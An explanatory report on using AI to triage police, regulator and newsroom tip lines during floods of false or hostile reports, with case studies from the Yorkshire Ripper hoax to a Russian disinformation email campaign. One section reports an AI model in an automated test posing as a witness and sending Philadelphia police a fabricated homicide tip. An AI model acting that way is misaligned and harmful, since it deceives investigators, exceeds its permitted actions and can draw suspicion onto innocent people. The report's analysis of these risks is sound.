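# AI Sorting of Tips in Live Investigations Under Floods of False Reports

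## How tip lines work and what a flood of false tips does

A tip line is a telephone number, web form or postal address through which an organisation collects information from people outside it. Police forces, government agencies, newsrooms and child-protection hotlines run them. A tip is an unsolicited report that may bear on a case or a story. Most tips lead nowhere, so somebody has to triage them, deciding which ones people will look at first, later or never. Some organisations, including the FBI, now use artificial intelligence for part of this work.

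Anyone can send a tip, and can send it many times. A flood begins when more tips arrive than reviewers can read in time to act on them, and it is adversarial if someone sends it to overload or mislead the reviewers. Whether AI should sort tips during a flood depends largely on where in the process it is used and what people still read after the sorting.

### From a phone call to an investigator

The FBI takes tips from the public at its National Threat Operations Center in Clarksburg, West Virginia. If a woman calls to say that a colleague has been talking about shooting people at work, a threat intake examiner answers. Examiners work in groups of eight to ten with a supervisory special agent, HSToday reported, and they get as much detail as they can from the caller before researching it. They search the bureau's own databases, open sources, social media and criminal records, according to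 the FBI's job notice *Threat Intake Examiner* (2025).

The examiner logs the call in a database, the Threat Intake Processing System, with a short synopsis. If the woman had used the web form, the examiner would have had only her typed words to start with. The examiner then judges how urgent the tip is and decides where to send it, either within the FBI or to another police agency. Threats to life move faster. The Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a route that sends such a tip straight to a local police agency or a fusion centre (an office where several agencies share intelligence) and notifies the FBI field office at the same time.

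The tip then enters Guardian, the FBI's system for tracking threats, according to *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. A supervisor closes it, asks staff to look further, or opens an assessment, which is a low-level inquiry that needs an authorised purpose but "no particular factual predication". A supervisor reviews the assessment every 30 days, and the office eventually closes it or converts it into an investigation, in which agents may use undercover operations and polygraphs. The process in a newsroom is shorter and ends with a reporter, but the steps of intake, logging, assessment and referral are much the same.

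Staff flag only a small share of incoming tips as serious. The Department of Justice, in its FBI budget request for fiscal year 2027, counted over two million calls and electronic tips in fiscal 2025, or about 5,500 a day. Just over 6,800 of them, roughly one in 300, concerned a threat to life. Nearly two decades earlier, in fiscal 2006, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that about 219,000 public tips had yielded some 2,800 terrorism-related incidents for follow-up, or one in 78. These fractions are the closest public figures to a base rate, the share of incoming tips that are real and useful, but they are still poor estimates of it because they reflect how staff classified the tips. Neither document reports how many tips proved true.

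### Five roles for AI

AI can play five roles in this sequence. One is to group tips about the same person or event and summarise each group. British detectives could have used this in the 1970s, when they were hunting Peter Sutcliffe, the "Yorkshire Ripper", who murdered 13 women. Their card index held a third of a million names at its height, the Huddersfield Examiner reported, and Sutcliffe was on four separate cards. But a summary can omit the one detail that mattered, and investigators may mistake 500 copies of a single message for reports from 500 witnesses.

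Ordering tips changes the sequence in which people review them but leaves every tip in the queue. In October 2024, Jacqueline Maguire, then the FBI's chief AI officer, said that AI helps to prioritise the workload while a human still assesses every tip, MeriTalk reported. One way to prioritise tips is with a score that estimates the probability that a tip has value as a lead, according to an official inventory quoted by FedScoop.

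Flagging picks out tips for urgent attention or a second look. An FBI official told a conference in 2024 that language software checks the synopses after a person has judged the tips, to see whether the person missed anything (The Washington Times, 2024). Maguire described a related check, which picks out tips that staff seem to have handled differently from similar ones. When flagging is used this way, a wrong flag takes a reviewer a few minutes to check and doesn't remove any tips from view. But a sender who knows which words trigger a flag can abuse the system by putting them in every message.

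Screening out removes tips so that no person reads them. Ordering can have the same effect when review capacity, the number of tips that people can assess in a given time, is too low. If reviewers finish the whole queue by evening, a true tip at the bottom waits a few hours. If they reach only the top tenth, the same tip joins the discard pile, which includes both the tips that software removed and those it ranked too low for anyone to reach. A rise in volume can therefore turn ordering into screening out, even if the agency does not change its software.

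In the last role, software sends the alert, opens the file or dispatches officers without human review. The FBI's fast route for threats to life currently starts with an examiner's judgement. If a model triggered that route instead, a false tip could bring armed police to a house before anyone had read it.

### Where floods come from

Many floods come from sincere people, because a famous case prompts thousands to report what they think they saw. In the Nancy Guthrie case, an Arizona sheriff's department took more than 4,000 calls within 24 hours. The murders of four University of Idaho students in 2022 drew nearly 40,000 tips, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that none played a direct role in the killer's capture. Lieutenant Darren Gilbertson of the Idaho State Police still called the public's involvement "absolutely" important, and said that FBI screeners had a good sense of which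 tips to hold back and which to pass to the main investigators.

Protest floods come from people who object to the tip line and want to make it useless. They are often not trying to be believed, so their messages may be deliberately absurd, which makes them easier to set aside. Hostile deception is harder to deal with because the sender tries to resemble an honest witness. Automated floods come from software that files a report whenever a rule matches. Nobody intends to deceive, and perhaps no person has judged the reports before they are sent. Child-protection lines are exposed to these floods because they take reports from companies as well as the public. Calling the company that runs the software may stop an automated flood, but it does not help against deliberate deception.

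These sources can mix. A hostile sender's messages are hard to spot when they arrive among thousands of sincere ones about the same case.

A hostile sender may try to exhaust the reviewers, which only requires many messages that take time to dismiss, or to make them believe something false, which requires very few messages but plausible ones. The Sutcliffe inquiry was both overloaded and deceived, although only the deception was planned.

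*R v John Samuel Humble*, by French, Harrison and Windsor Lewis, reports that a hoaxer sent three letters and a tape recording between March 1978 and June 1979, claiming to be the Yorkshire Ripper. The Independent reported that the messages convinced officers because they contained details the police wrongly believed to be secret, and the inquiry diverted resources to Wearside, in north-east England. The letters also made it harder to tell which murders were linked, because the writer claimed to have killed Joan Harrison in Preston. *The Yorkshire Ripper Case*, Byford's official review of the investigation (1981), recorded that her killing was very significant for the decisions of senior officers. Lancashire police later concluded that Sutcliffe had not killed her.

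The worst effect was on the true leads. Detectives checked every other tip against the hoaxer's letters and tape and ruled out suspects who did not match, including Sutcliffe, whose handwriting was different. The Secret Library Leeds (2019) relates that a separate police review, by Sampson, found that the grounds for elimination rested wholly on the assumption that the killer had written the three letters and made the tape.

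Meanwhile the incident room was swamped with material that the hoaxer had not sent, much of it produced by the police themselves. In one exercise, officers examined the tyres of vehicles across West Yorkshire and filled out a card for each car they eliminated. The Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament that the police had given "excessive credence" to the letters and tape and that the incident room had become "overloaded with unprocessed information" (Hansard, 1982). An attacker today could try to mislead investigators and overload them at the same time, since overworked reviewers have less time to check a plausible story.

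### Two errors and who bears them

Triage goes wrong when reviewers miss a real tip or investigators pursue a false one. A missed tip mainly harms victims, who usually have no idea that a warning existed. On 25 November 1980 Trevor Birdsall, a friend of Sutcliffe's, wrote to the police and named him. Officers marked the letter "Priority No 1" and made out an index card, and a policewoman found that Sutcliffe already had three others. The Huddersfield Examiner, citing Byford's findings, reported that the papers then stayed in a filing tray. The tip was lost even though someone had recognised it as urgent. Police in Sheffield arrested Sutcliffe more than five weeks after Birdsall wrote. British forces later adopted a computer system, HOLMES, and common incident-room rules, whose origin the College of Policing's *Major incident room standardised administrative procedures (MIRSAP)* traces to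 Byford's review.

Tip lines can mishandle serious tips even without a flood of false ones. More than a month before a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, a caller warned the FBI that the future gunman owned guns and was planning a school shooting. The Associated Press's *A look at FBI call center that failed to flag tip* reports that the information never reached agents in Florida. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Tips* (2024) later covered 327 child sexual abuse files, and auditors sent 42 of them, or 13%, back to FBI headquarters because they might need immediate attention. In one, the bureau had taken no appropriate action for over a year on an allegation against a registered sex offender, who allegedly abused at least one more child in the meantime. People made all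 of these mistakes on ordinary days, and a fair judgement of AI triage has to compare it with that record rather than with an imaginary office where staff read and act on everything.

A false tip that investigators pursue wastes their time and harms the person it names even more. FBI staff may open an assessment on thin grounds, and the permitted methods include informants and physical surveillance that needs no court order. GAO repeats an example from the bureau's manual in which a marina owner reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat for three days and asked for charts. That alone does not justify an assessment, but the report may justify one if the owner adds that the men asked him to circle military installations and nuclear power plants on the charts. The rule is sensible when callers are honest, but a malicious caller could prompt an inquiry into five strangers by inventing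 one sentence.

From 2018 to 2024, the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments of the types GAO studied. In the category that includes assessments prompted by public tips, about 14% became investigations. The other 86% can't all be counted as false alarms from the public, because some began with police or agents and some may have been closed too soon. A 2020 review by the Inspector General found weaknesses that may have kept the bureau from fully investigating people who later committed terrorist attacks. But many of those assessments must have concerned people who had done nothing, some of whom will never learn they were assessed. Agencies have a reason to err towards pursuing tips, because a missed warning tends to come to light after a disaster, while an unjustified inquiry may never become public.

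The two errors can also harm the same person. In Detroit in 2001, a woman recognised her uncle in images from a petrol-station camera. A retired investigator told the Associated Press that her tip solved the death of a baby and stopped the authorities from pursuing the wrong person. If nobody had read her tip, an innocent suspect would have suffered as a result.

### How many people a flood would need

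If a reviewer needs five minutes for each tip, one person can clear 96 in an eight-hour day. The FBI told The Washington Times in 2024 that it received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, which would require about 45 reviewers on duty at that rate. If an attacker added ten false tips for every ordinary one, the total would rise to 47,300 a day, and the FBI would need nearly 500 reviewers.

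| Day | Tips | Reviewers at 5 minutes a tip | Reviewers at 15 minutes a tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 4,300 | 45 | 135 |
| Fiscal 2025 average | about 5,500 | 58 | 172 |
| Record day reported in September 2024 | over 7,000 | at least 73 | at least 219 |
| 2024 average plus ten times as many false tips | 47,300 | 493 | 1,479 |

The five-minute figure is an assumption, and probably too low for a telephone call followed by database searches. The figures also leave out breaks and count only the reviewers on duty. To keep 45 reviewers on duty seven days a week with staff who work five, an agency must employ 63.

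A line with 45 reviewers has almost no spare capacity. They can clear 4,320 tips a day, so a single day of the flood leaves 42,980 unread. Clearing that backlog at 20 spare reviews a day would take almost six years. Five extra reviewers would shorten that to about 12 weeks, which is far too long for a kidnapping. Overtime, which the FBI sometimes makes compulsory for its examiners when volume is extremely high, helps only a little. Twelve-hour shifts would let the 45 reviewers clear 6,480 tips a day, which is fewer than arrived on the record day and about a seventh of a day's tips in the flood.

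If the reviewers worked through the flood in random order on ordinary shifts, a true tip would have about one chance in eleven of reaching a person on the day it arrived. This is the strongest practical reason to let software do some of the sorting, but it applies only to surges. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has made a broader claim, that human staff would never get through all the tips without AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks*. At five minutes a tip, however, 58 people could get through an average day's intake in 2025. At fifteen minutes a tip, it would take 172 people, which would be expensive but feasible.

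Reading a tip also takes less work than assessing it. The 127,000 assessments that GAO counted over seven years average about 50 a day. If only 1% of the attacker's 43,000 false tips got past the intake desk and each led to an assessment, field offices would face 430 more every day. To limit the increase to 50 a day, the sorting would have to stop about 999 of every 1,000 false tips. It would need to maintain both high precision (the share of tips marked as important that are real) and high recall (the share of real tips that it brings to a reviewer) under attack. The FBI received an average of about 19 threat-to-life tips a day in fiscal 2025, and a filter with 90% recall would hold back about two of them daily.

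## Floods on police and government tip lines

Most floods on public record are smaller than the hypothetical flood of 43,000 false tips a day, and many of the false tips in them were jokes. The damage they did had little to do with their size. Four messages in the Yorkshire Ripper case did more harm than the 12,000 complaints that people sent to an auditor in Utah.

### Protest floods

In early May 2024 the Utah State Auditor opened an online form for complaints under House Bill 257, a new law that restricts bathrooms and changing rooms in government buildings by sex. The legislature had ordered the office to take complaints that government bodies had broken the law, and many opponents of the law sent nonsense. The form received over 10,000 frivolous complaints in less than two weeks, and staff had not yet found a legitimate complaint, according to the office's *State Auditor Releases Sample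 of Frivolous HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024). Spammers also tried to overwhelm the form but could not bring it down.

By 22 May the total had passed 12,000. In *State Auditor Provides Update for Screened HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024), John Dougall, then Utah's state auditor, called most of them "frivolous at best and transparent hoaxes at worst". His staff kept five for closer review, or about one in 2,400. None of the five clearly alleged that a government body had broken the law, but Dougall thought each might be a good-faith attempt to report a violation.

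Staff seem to have recognised the false complaints mainly by their content. Dougall released a sample with the vulgar and threatening language left in, but he did not explain how the screening worked or whether software helped. Obvious jokes are quick to reject. One person could get through 12,000 complaints in about 33 hours at ten seconds each, but would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, at five minutes each.

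The Utah State Auditor's office investigated all five complaints in June. Its *Office of the State Auditor Completes Investigation of Two HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024) does not give the results for four of them. Investigators could not substantiate the fifth, which concerned the Department of Corrections, but they discovered that the department lacked a privacy compliance plan required by law. By then, a sixth complaint had alleged that nobody had adopted a plan for the bathrooms in the east building of the Capitol complex. The auditor found that neither of the two state bodies that might have been responsible had a plan, and could not determine which of them had to write one.

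The Corrections complaint is hard to classify as true or false. Investigators could not confirm what it alleged, but it led them to a real breach. If they had recorded it as false and later used their records to train software, the software would have learned to discard similar complaints.

By 14 May, staff at the Utah office had deleted the overwhelming majority of submissions, so nobody can now reread them to look for sincere complaints discarded with the jokes. Some of the rejected complaints were probably sincere but outside the office's powers. Dougall said that people on both sides of the debate wrongly expected him to investigate individuals. The office would have discarded an honest report about a stranger in a bathroom along with the hoaxes, so it would be a mistake to treat all 12,000 complaints as lies.

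A telephone line is easier to block than a web form, because even an absurd call occupies an operator. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which now uses an AI tool to process tips, opened the Victims of Immigration Crime Engagement (VOICE) hotline on 26 April 2017. Its stated purpose was to give information to victims of crimes committed by deportable immigrants, and it was not meant for reporting crimes. Opponents campaigned online for people to call about aliens from outer space.

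ICE's spokesman, Bryan Cox, said that the line "was not disrupted", although he also accused the campaign of trying to harm victims. Snopes' *Immigrant Crime Hotline Stalls After Barrage of Prank 'Alien' Calls* (2017) gave reason to doubt his denial, reporting that the site's staff called four times on the day after the launch and each time heard a recording saying that the call centre was unavailable because of high call volume.

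Internal emails later showed that Cox was wrong. The news site The Verge obtained the emails through a freedom of information request and published its findings in October 2018. Snopes added the findings to its article the following year. On the day after the launch, the hotline received more than 16,400 calls. Just over 2,100 entered the queue, and operators answered 260. Some callers waited 79 minutes. One official estimated that the hotline would need another 400 operators if calls continued at that rate.

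Operators therefore answered about one call in 63. Roughly 87% of the calls never entered the queue, so the hotline in effect screened them out by chance, before a person or a program had considered what the caller wanted.

Callers who did get through to an operator could still waste time, because a hoax that starts like an ordinary report takes just as long to hear until the joke becomes clear. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who devised the campaign, told Snopes that he gave an operator false information about a crime before claiming that a UFO had abducted him. The operator said they would make a note of it.

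ICE soon created a category for prank calls. On the second day after the launch, operators tagged 0.6% of the calls that got through as requests for victim services and another 6.7% as reports of crime, which the line was not supposed to take. If 0.6% of the previous day's 16,400 calls had come from people seeking victim services, there would have been about 98 such calls, and operators would have answered one or two. The estimate is rough because the percentage comes from a different day and some people must have called repeatedly. A victim who gave up after an hour on hold would have been recorded only as an unanswered call.

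The third protest flood was aimed at a private group rather than a government office. In 2021 Texas Right to Life, which opposes abortion, set up a website for reporting suspected breaches of a new state law. The law lets private citizens sue people who help a woman obtain an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. Opponents sent invented reports, many of them obvious jokes. The site soon went offline, mainly because its host, GoDaddy, withdrew service over a breach of its rules on collecting information about people without their consent. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a flood can do. Outsiders also cannot tell how many reports were false or whether any were usable, because the group had no duty to publish a count.

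### Two people and 33,000 tips

A few people can flood a tip line. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the agency received a record 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

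The same two people sent about 12,000 more tips the following year, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law firm Carlton Fields puts their total for 2023 at about 7,000. That brings their three-year total to roughly 33,000, nearly half of all the whistleblower tips the agency received in that period.

| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two senders | From everyone else |
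|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

Tips from two people made the totals misleading in both years. The total rose by 36% in 2024, but the number of tips from everyone else hardly changed, so the rise didn't reflect a surge of public interest. In 2025 the total rose by only 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by about a third, which may have been the more important change for the agency.

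The two prolific senders could also have distorted the SEC's picture of what people were reporting. Senders choose the category for their own tips, and the most common category in 2025 was market manipulation, with about 7,600 tips (28%). The published breakdown appears to include the two senders' tips. If it does, they sent enough to account for that whole category, but the breakdown does not show which categories they chose.

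The SEC has not said in its annual figures that these tips were worthless. The law generally forbids the agency to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, which may be one reason it gives so little detail. The tips may have been repetitive or computer-generated, or some may have been useful. The two senders' 14,000 tips in 2024 made up almost a third of the 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals the SEC counted that year. If staff spent 15 minutes on each of the 14,000, they would have needed 3,500 hours, or nearly a year's work for two full-time employees.

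Limiting how many tips one person may send could reduce a flood, but a strict limit might also shut out people who learn more over time. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes a whistleblower whose tip caused staff to open an investigation and who then uncovered and reported further violations. The later reports led to a broader case, and the whistleblower received more than $600,000. It would be safer to group each person's tips and have a reviewer read the new material in them, so that repeated messages from one sender do not delay tips from others.

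The SEC can already bar people from the programme if they file three or more award claims that it finds frivolous or unconnected to the case. A person who sends thousands of tips without claiming an award would not trigger this rule. The SEC barred five claimants in 2025 but does not link any of them to the two prolific senders.

The agency noticed the pattern because it could attribute the tips to two people. If they had used thousands of different names, the same messages might have looked like a wave of public concern. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many separate sources. Rules that count tips per sender fail against this kind of attack, and an anonymous tip line has even less information about who sent each tip.

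### Sincere tips and hoaxes in one queue

The Nancy Guthrie case involved both public concern and deliberate deception. Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, at the start of February 2026. Investigators received over 50,000 tips and calls. Most of the people who contacted them presumably wanted to help, but the volume was a problem. One reviewer would need 521 eight-hour days to spend five minutes on each of 50,000 contacts.

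There were also ransom notes. Investigators judged some to be fake but did not settle whether others were genuine. Even a probable hoax is hard to put aside, because ignoring a real note could lead to the victim's death. One hoax note can therefore take up far more of the investigators' time than a sincere caller's vague sighting. Publicity encourages sincere callers, but hoaxers can also use details from the news to make their notes convincing.

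The figure of 50,000 combines tips and calls, and one person may have made several, so it is not a count of separate leads. Until investigators know what happened to Guthrie, they cannot reliably tell how many of the tips were useful. Even then, they may be unable to distinguish a true tip that led nowhere from a mistaken one.

### Four messages in the Ripper inquiry

The three letters and the tape in the Yorkshire Ripper case added almost nothing to the inquiry's workload. They did so much harm because senior officers used them to judge everything else.

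A false tip made a correct tip naming Peter Sutcliffe seem less credible. The same could happen with a computer system. If investigators entered that the killer came from Wearside, the system would rank tips about men from Yorkshire lower, even if it interpreted each tip accurately. This is a form of poisoning, in which someone plants false material that distorts a system's later output.

More tips could not correct the mistake. John Humble, the hoaxer, telephoned the police in September 1979 to say that the tape was a fake, but by then his anonymous call was one of a great many claims, and it made no difference to the inquiry.

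Sutcliffe murdered three more women after Humble's hoax tape arrived in June 1979. Nobody can establish that detectives would have caught Sutcliffe sooner without the hoax. They had interviewed him several times, and the disorder in the incident room might have been enough to let him escape anyway.

Sutcliffe's confession in January 1981 exposed the hoax. The police identified Humble 24 years later through DNA from one of the envelopes. A court jailed him in 2006 for perverting the course of justice.

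### A witness statement written by a machine

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses and software developers. Nobody had told it to mislead the police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model visited randomly selected web pages, invented example tasks and carried them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the department asks the public for information about open cases.

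Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model filled out the form as though it were a witness. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, which began, "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to make contact if the information was relevant.

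The model had seen nobody, and Bot Mutiny notes that the page did not describe a perpetrator. This was the only sign in the message that something was wrong, and it would not have been enough to expose the tip, because a sincere witness might have read a description in a newspaper. The message contained no clothing, vehicle or exact time that a detective could check, but many honest tips are vague in the same way.

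Nobody noticed the submission until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met with them the next day. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended behaviour.

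The police then looked for the tip and found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the tip had never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, where staff would have vetted it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the tip entered police records but the email that should have announced it went to spam. The accounts could both be true, but they leave open what was filtered. A filter may have judged the tip suspicious, or an ordinary mail filter may have caught an automatic notification without assessing the tip. Police officials did not explain the spam label to ABC News.

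The department said that its safeguards had limited the impact, and no detective spent time on the tip. But the police did not know the tip existed for 81 days, and then learned from Anthropic that it was false. A real witness who typed the same words might also have received no response, and no company would have called in October to point out the mistake. The public accounts do not show how many genuine tips the spam label had hidden.

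Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact", but the police said that the limited impact did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a killing. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the test, added a validation step for future tests and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

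This single tip was sent unintentionally and is not evidence that anyone has used AI to flood a police tip line. It does show that the remedy of calling the company behind automated reports works only if the police know that software wrote them and whose software it was. In this case Anthropic had logs and chose to report what it found, but someone trying to deceive the police would not keep logs or come forward.

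### Why plausible floods would be harder

None of these organisations published a check of its discard pile, so nobody can calculate the recall of its triage. A useful check would have taken little work. If Utah's staff had kept the deleted complaints, carefully read a random 300 and found no sincere ones, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were sincere. That would still have allowed for up to 120 sincere complaints among the 12,000, but the office doesn't have even this loose a limit for the complaints it deleted.

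Utah's figures also give a rough idea of how long a flood of plausible complaints would take to investigate. The office investigated six complaints in the first 19 days of June. At that pace, it would have needed about 104 years if all 12,000 had been plausible allegations about named buildings that each required as much investigation. If only 1% had been plausible, it would have needed just over a year. The office might have worked faster under pressure, since it had no other complaints waiting when it finished. But even at ten times the speed, investigating all 12,000 would have taken a decade.

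Software could score very well on the protest messages from Utah and VOICE by learning to recognise jokes and insults. The Philadelphia message contained neither, and a high score on the protest messages would be almost no guide to whether the software could spot a false witness who writes calmly and gives a street name.

The record also over-represents crude floods. Investigators count an absurd tip as false on the day it arrives, but they may believe a plausible false one or leave it unresolved, and in either case it is not recorded as false. Officers believed Humble's messages for about a year and a half after the tape arrived, and might have continued to if Sutcliffe had not confessed. The shortage of documented plausible floods is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

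Plausible lies used to take some effort to produce. Humble wrote his letters by hand and recorded his own voice. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a usable imitation of a witness as a by-product of a test, with no special knowledge of the case. A hostile sender can now produce thousands of plausible lies without having to choose between quality and volume.

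## Floods on newsrooms and child-protection hotlines

Since at least August 2023, a pro-Russian campaign has been sending journalists forged videos and photographs and asking them to verify the material. Researchers call the campaign Operation Overload, Matryoshka or Storm-1679. The emails look like messages from concerned readers, which makes them harder to dismiss than the jokes sent to the Utah auditor. Most of the reports that swamp child-protection hotlines, by contrast, come from companies that identify themselves and file the reports because the law requires it.

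### Requests to check a forgery

The operators first post a fake on Russian-language Telegram channels, then on pro-Kremlin websites and X, and finally email fact-checkers links to those posts. Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) traced this sequence in *Operation Overload*, for CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London non-profit that tracks disinformation. A journalist who searches for the story finds it in several places and may conclude that it is spreading, although the same people posted it in all of them.

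The researchers collected 221 emails from 20 organisations. The senders posed as concerned citizens, and their subject lines included "Please check" and "Bedbug news". The researchers also gathered more than 250 fakes that the campaign spread between August 2023 and April 2024. Over 150 were videos, most with the logo of a real news outlet. One used the logo of the German broadcaster BR24 and claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had stolen, cooked and eaten tropical fish from the Berlin aquarium where he worked. His photograph came from a Russian dating site.

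Another 53 items were pictures of graffiti in European cities, many of them mocking Ukraine's president or Western leaders. Hannes Mareen, an image-forensics researcher at Ghent University, tested them with detection software and found moderate to strong signs of forgery in 32, weak signs in ten and none in the other 11. An expert with good tools therefore had little or no technical evidence against 21 of the pictures, and a reporter on a deadline would probably not have found more. The operators also combined their forgeries, putting one graffiti picture inside a fake Le Parisien newspaper article so that each seemed to confirm the other.

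On X, one account would post a fake and a second would reply to newsrooms with a link to it. One of these accounts posted 128 replies to more than 140 organisations within a few hours. The researchers identified 100 accounts in the network, which targeted over 800 organisations in more than 75 countries.

### Three emails a day

Each newsroom saw only a fraction of the campaign's emails. Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster (2024), in *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024*, estimated that the operators sent 71,000 emails between January and the start of September 2024. They multiplied the number of emails CheckFirst had received by 245, the number of addresses on a contact list the operators used. This assumes that the average address received as many emails as CheckFirst did. Gilbert, in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, reports the researchers' later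 figure of up to 170,000 emails.

| Period | Estimated emails | Addresses | Emails per address | Emails per address per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2024 | 71,000 | 245 | about 290 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | up to 170,000 | over 240 | about 700 | just under 3 |

Three more tips a day would make little difference to the FBI, which receives 5,500, but three emails a day could be a lot for a small newsroom. A fact-checker can't determine in five minutes whether a video is forged. If each check took two hours, the three emails would fill most of one person's working day.

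AI made the fakes easier to produce. The researchers counted 230 distinct items from July 2023 to June 2024, slightly fewer than in their original report, and 587 in the eight months or so to May 2025, a rise from about 19 a month to about 70. They found that the operators had made most of the newer items with free, publicly available AI tools. In one video, Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, appeared to urge Germans to riot and vote for a far-right party. The operators had added a cloned voice to footage of her discussing a prize.

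Mareen thought a human designer had probably drawn the earlier graffiti. The operators reused those pictures in videos, screenshots and emails, perhaps because they had taken so much work to make. With image generators, they could make a new picture each time. The researchers attribute the increase to AI, which is plausible. But the operators may also have had more staff or money, and researchers who knew what to look for may have found more fakes.

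Gilbert reports that the operators did not use AI to write the emails. This mattered because the emails' repetitive wording was one of the easiest ways to recognise them.

### How the researchers linked the messages

The 20 organisations that shared their emails supplied about 11 each on average. In a single inbox, 11 requests from different people might have looked like ordinary public interest in the war in Ukraine. When the researchers combined the emails, they could see that different organisations had received identical text.

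The emails also came almost entirely from Gmail accounts, whose addresses often combined a first name, a surname and a number. They repeatedly linked to the same Telegram channels. They arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for major Western public holidays, including a long weekend in May 2024. Three Telegram channels posted the same image within one second of each other, about 15 seconds after it was first uploaded. Any one of these details could have an innocent explanation, but together they are very hard to explain as the work of unconnected citizens.

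On 29 February 2024 the German outlet CORRECTIV received an email partly in Russian, apparently because one of the senders made a mistake. The same day, CORRECTIV and three other organisations received the same content in English from another address.

Evidence about who was behind the campaign came later. Someone using a Russian residential internet address had logged in to one of the accounts as it sent emails in August 2024. That person may not have been at the address, because people can route their traffic through someone else's connection. QR codes in some of the fakes also led the researchers to an employee of Otri, a Russian marketing agency. Meyer (2026) reports in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* that earlier investigators suspected links to the Social Design Agency and Struktura, two companies that run influence campaigns for Russia's presidential administration.

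A newsroom can protect itself without settling that question, as long as it knows that the requests have a single source. The QR codes posed a separate risk to anyone who followed them. They led to the real website of VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, but the operators could change the destination at any time, so a link that was harmless when a reviewer or a program checked it might later lead to malicious software.

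### What the sender gains from a debunking

In February 2024 a CORRECTIV journalist replied to one of the senders with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they trusted the outlet's judgement, then asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible".

Forgers can benefit from an article that exposes their forgery, because it repeats the claim to readers who might never have seen it on Telegram, and some will remember the claim better than the correction. If a fact-checker gives a cautious verdict such as "partially true", the forgers can quote it as support. The article also takes up hours that the newsroom could have spent on other work.

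For a sample of about 50 fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets, or about five per fake. Some fakes attracted dozens. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* summary counted these articles as evidence that the campaign had achieved its goals in its first months. The articles show that the campaign used up a great deal of fact-checkers' and journalists' effort, much of it duplicated, but not that readers believed the stories or that the debunkings spread them further than the operators could have alone.

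The timing of the posts is just as hard to interpret. The researchers charted the spread of one fake and found that posts peaked when fact-checkers published debunkings. The posts then stopped, apart from occasional reposts weeks later. This pattern is consistent with the operators wanting the debunkings and moving on once they had them, but also with the debunkings having worked.

A newsroom therefore has to decide both whether a story is fake and whether a fake deserves an article. A fake that almost nobody has seen is better left alone, but ignoring every fake would be a mistake. In 2025 the campaign's TikTok videos reached three million views from only 13 accounts, and a correction might have helped some of those viewers. However, the operators also fake signs of popularity by posting the same story in many places and writing to newsrooms as members of the public. Software that ranked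 stories for debunking by how many people asked about them would help the operators get the coverage they want.

CheckFirst later advised journalists to be wary of reporting on isolated fakes and to explain the wider campaign whenever they covered one. Such coverage teaches readers to recognise later forgeries, and the campaign's operators benefit less from the attention.

### Recognising the campaign

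By January 2025 some of the campaign's targets no longer felt overwhelmed. *Operation Overload in SEE* (2025), from SEE Check, a group of fact-checkers in south-east Europe, reported that the emails were still coming but had much less effect. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian organisation Faktograf said staff had at first taken a few of them for real inquiries, until suspicious attachments and Telegram links appeared. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje, in Serbia, said the emails were always in English and full of words such as "scandal" and "shock", and called them "a pretty stereotypical bot job". Fact-checkers warned one another and learned to ignore the messages.

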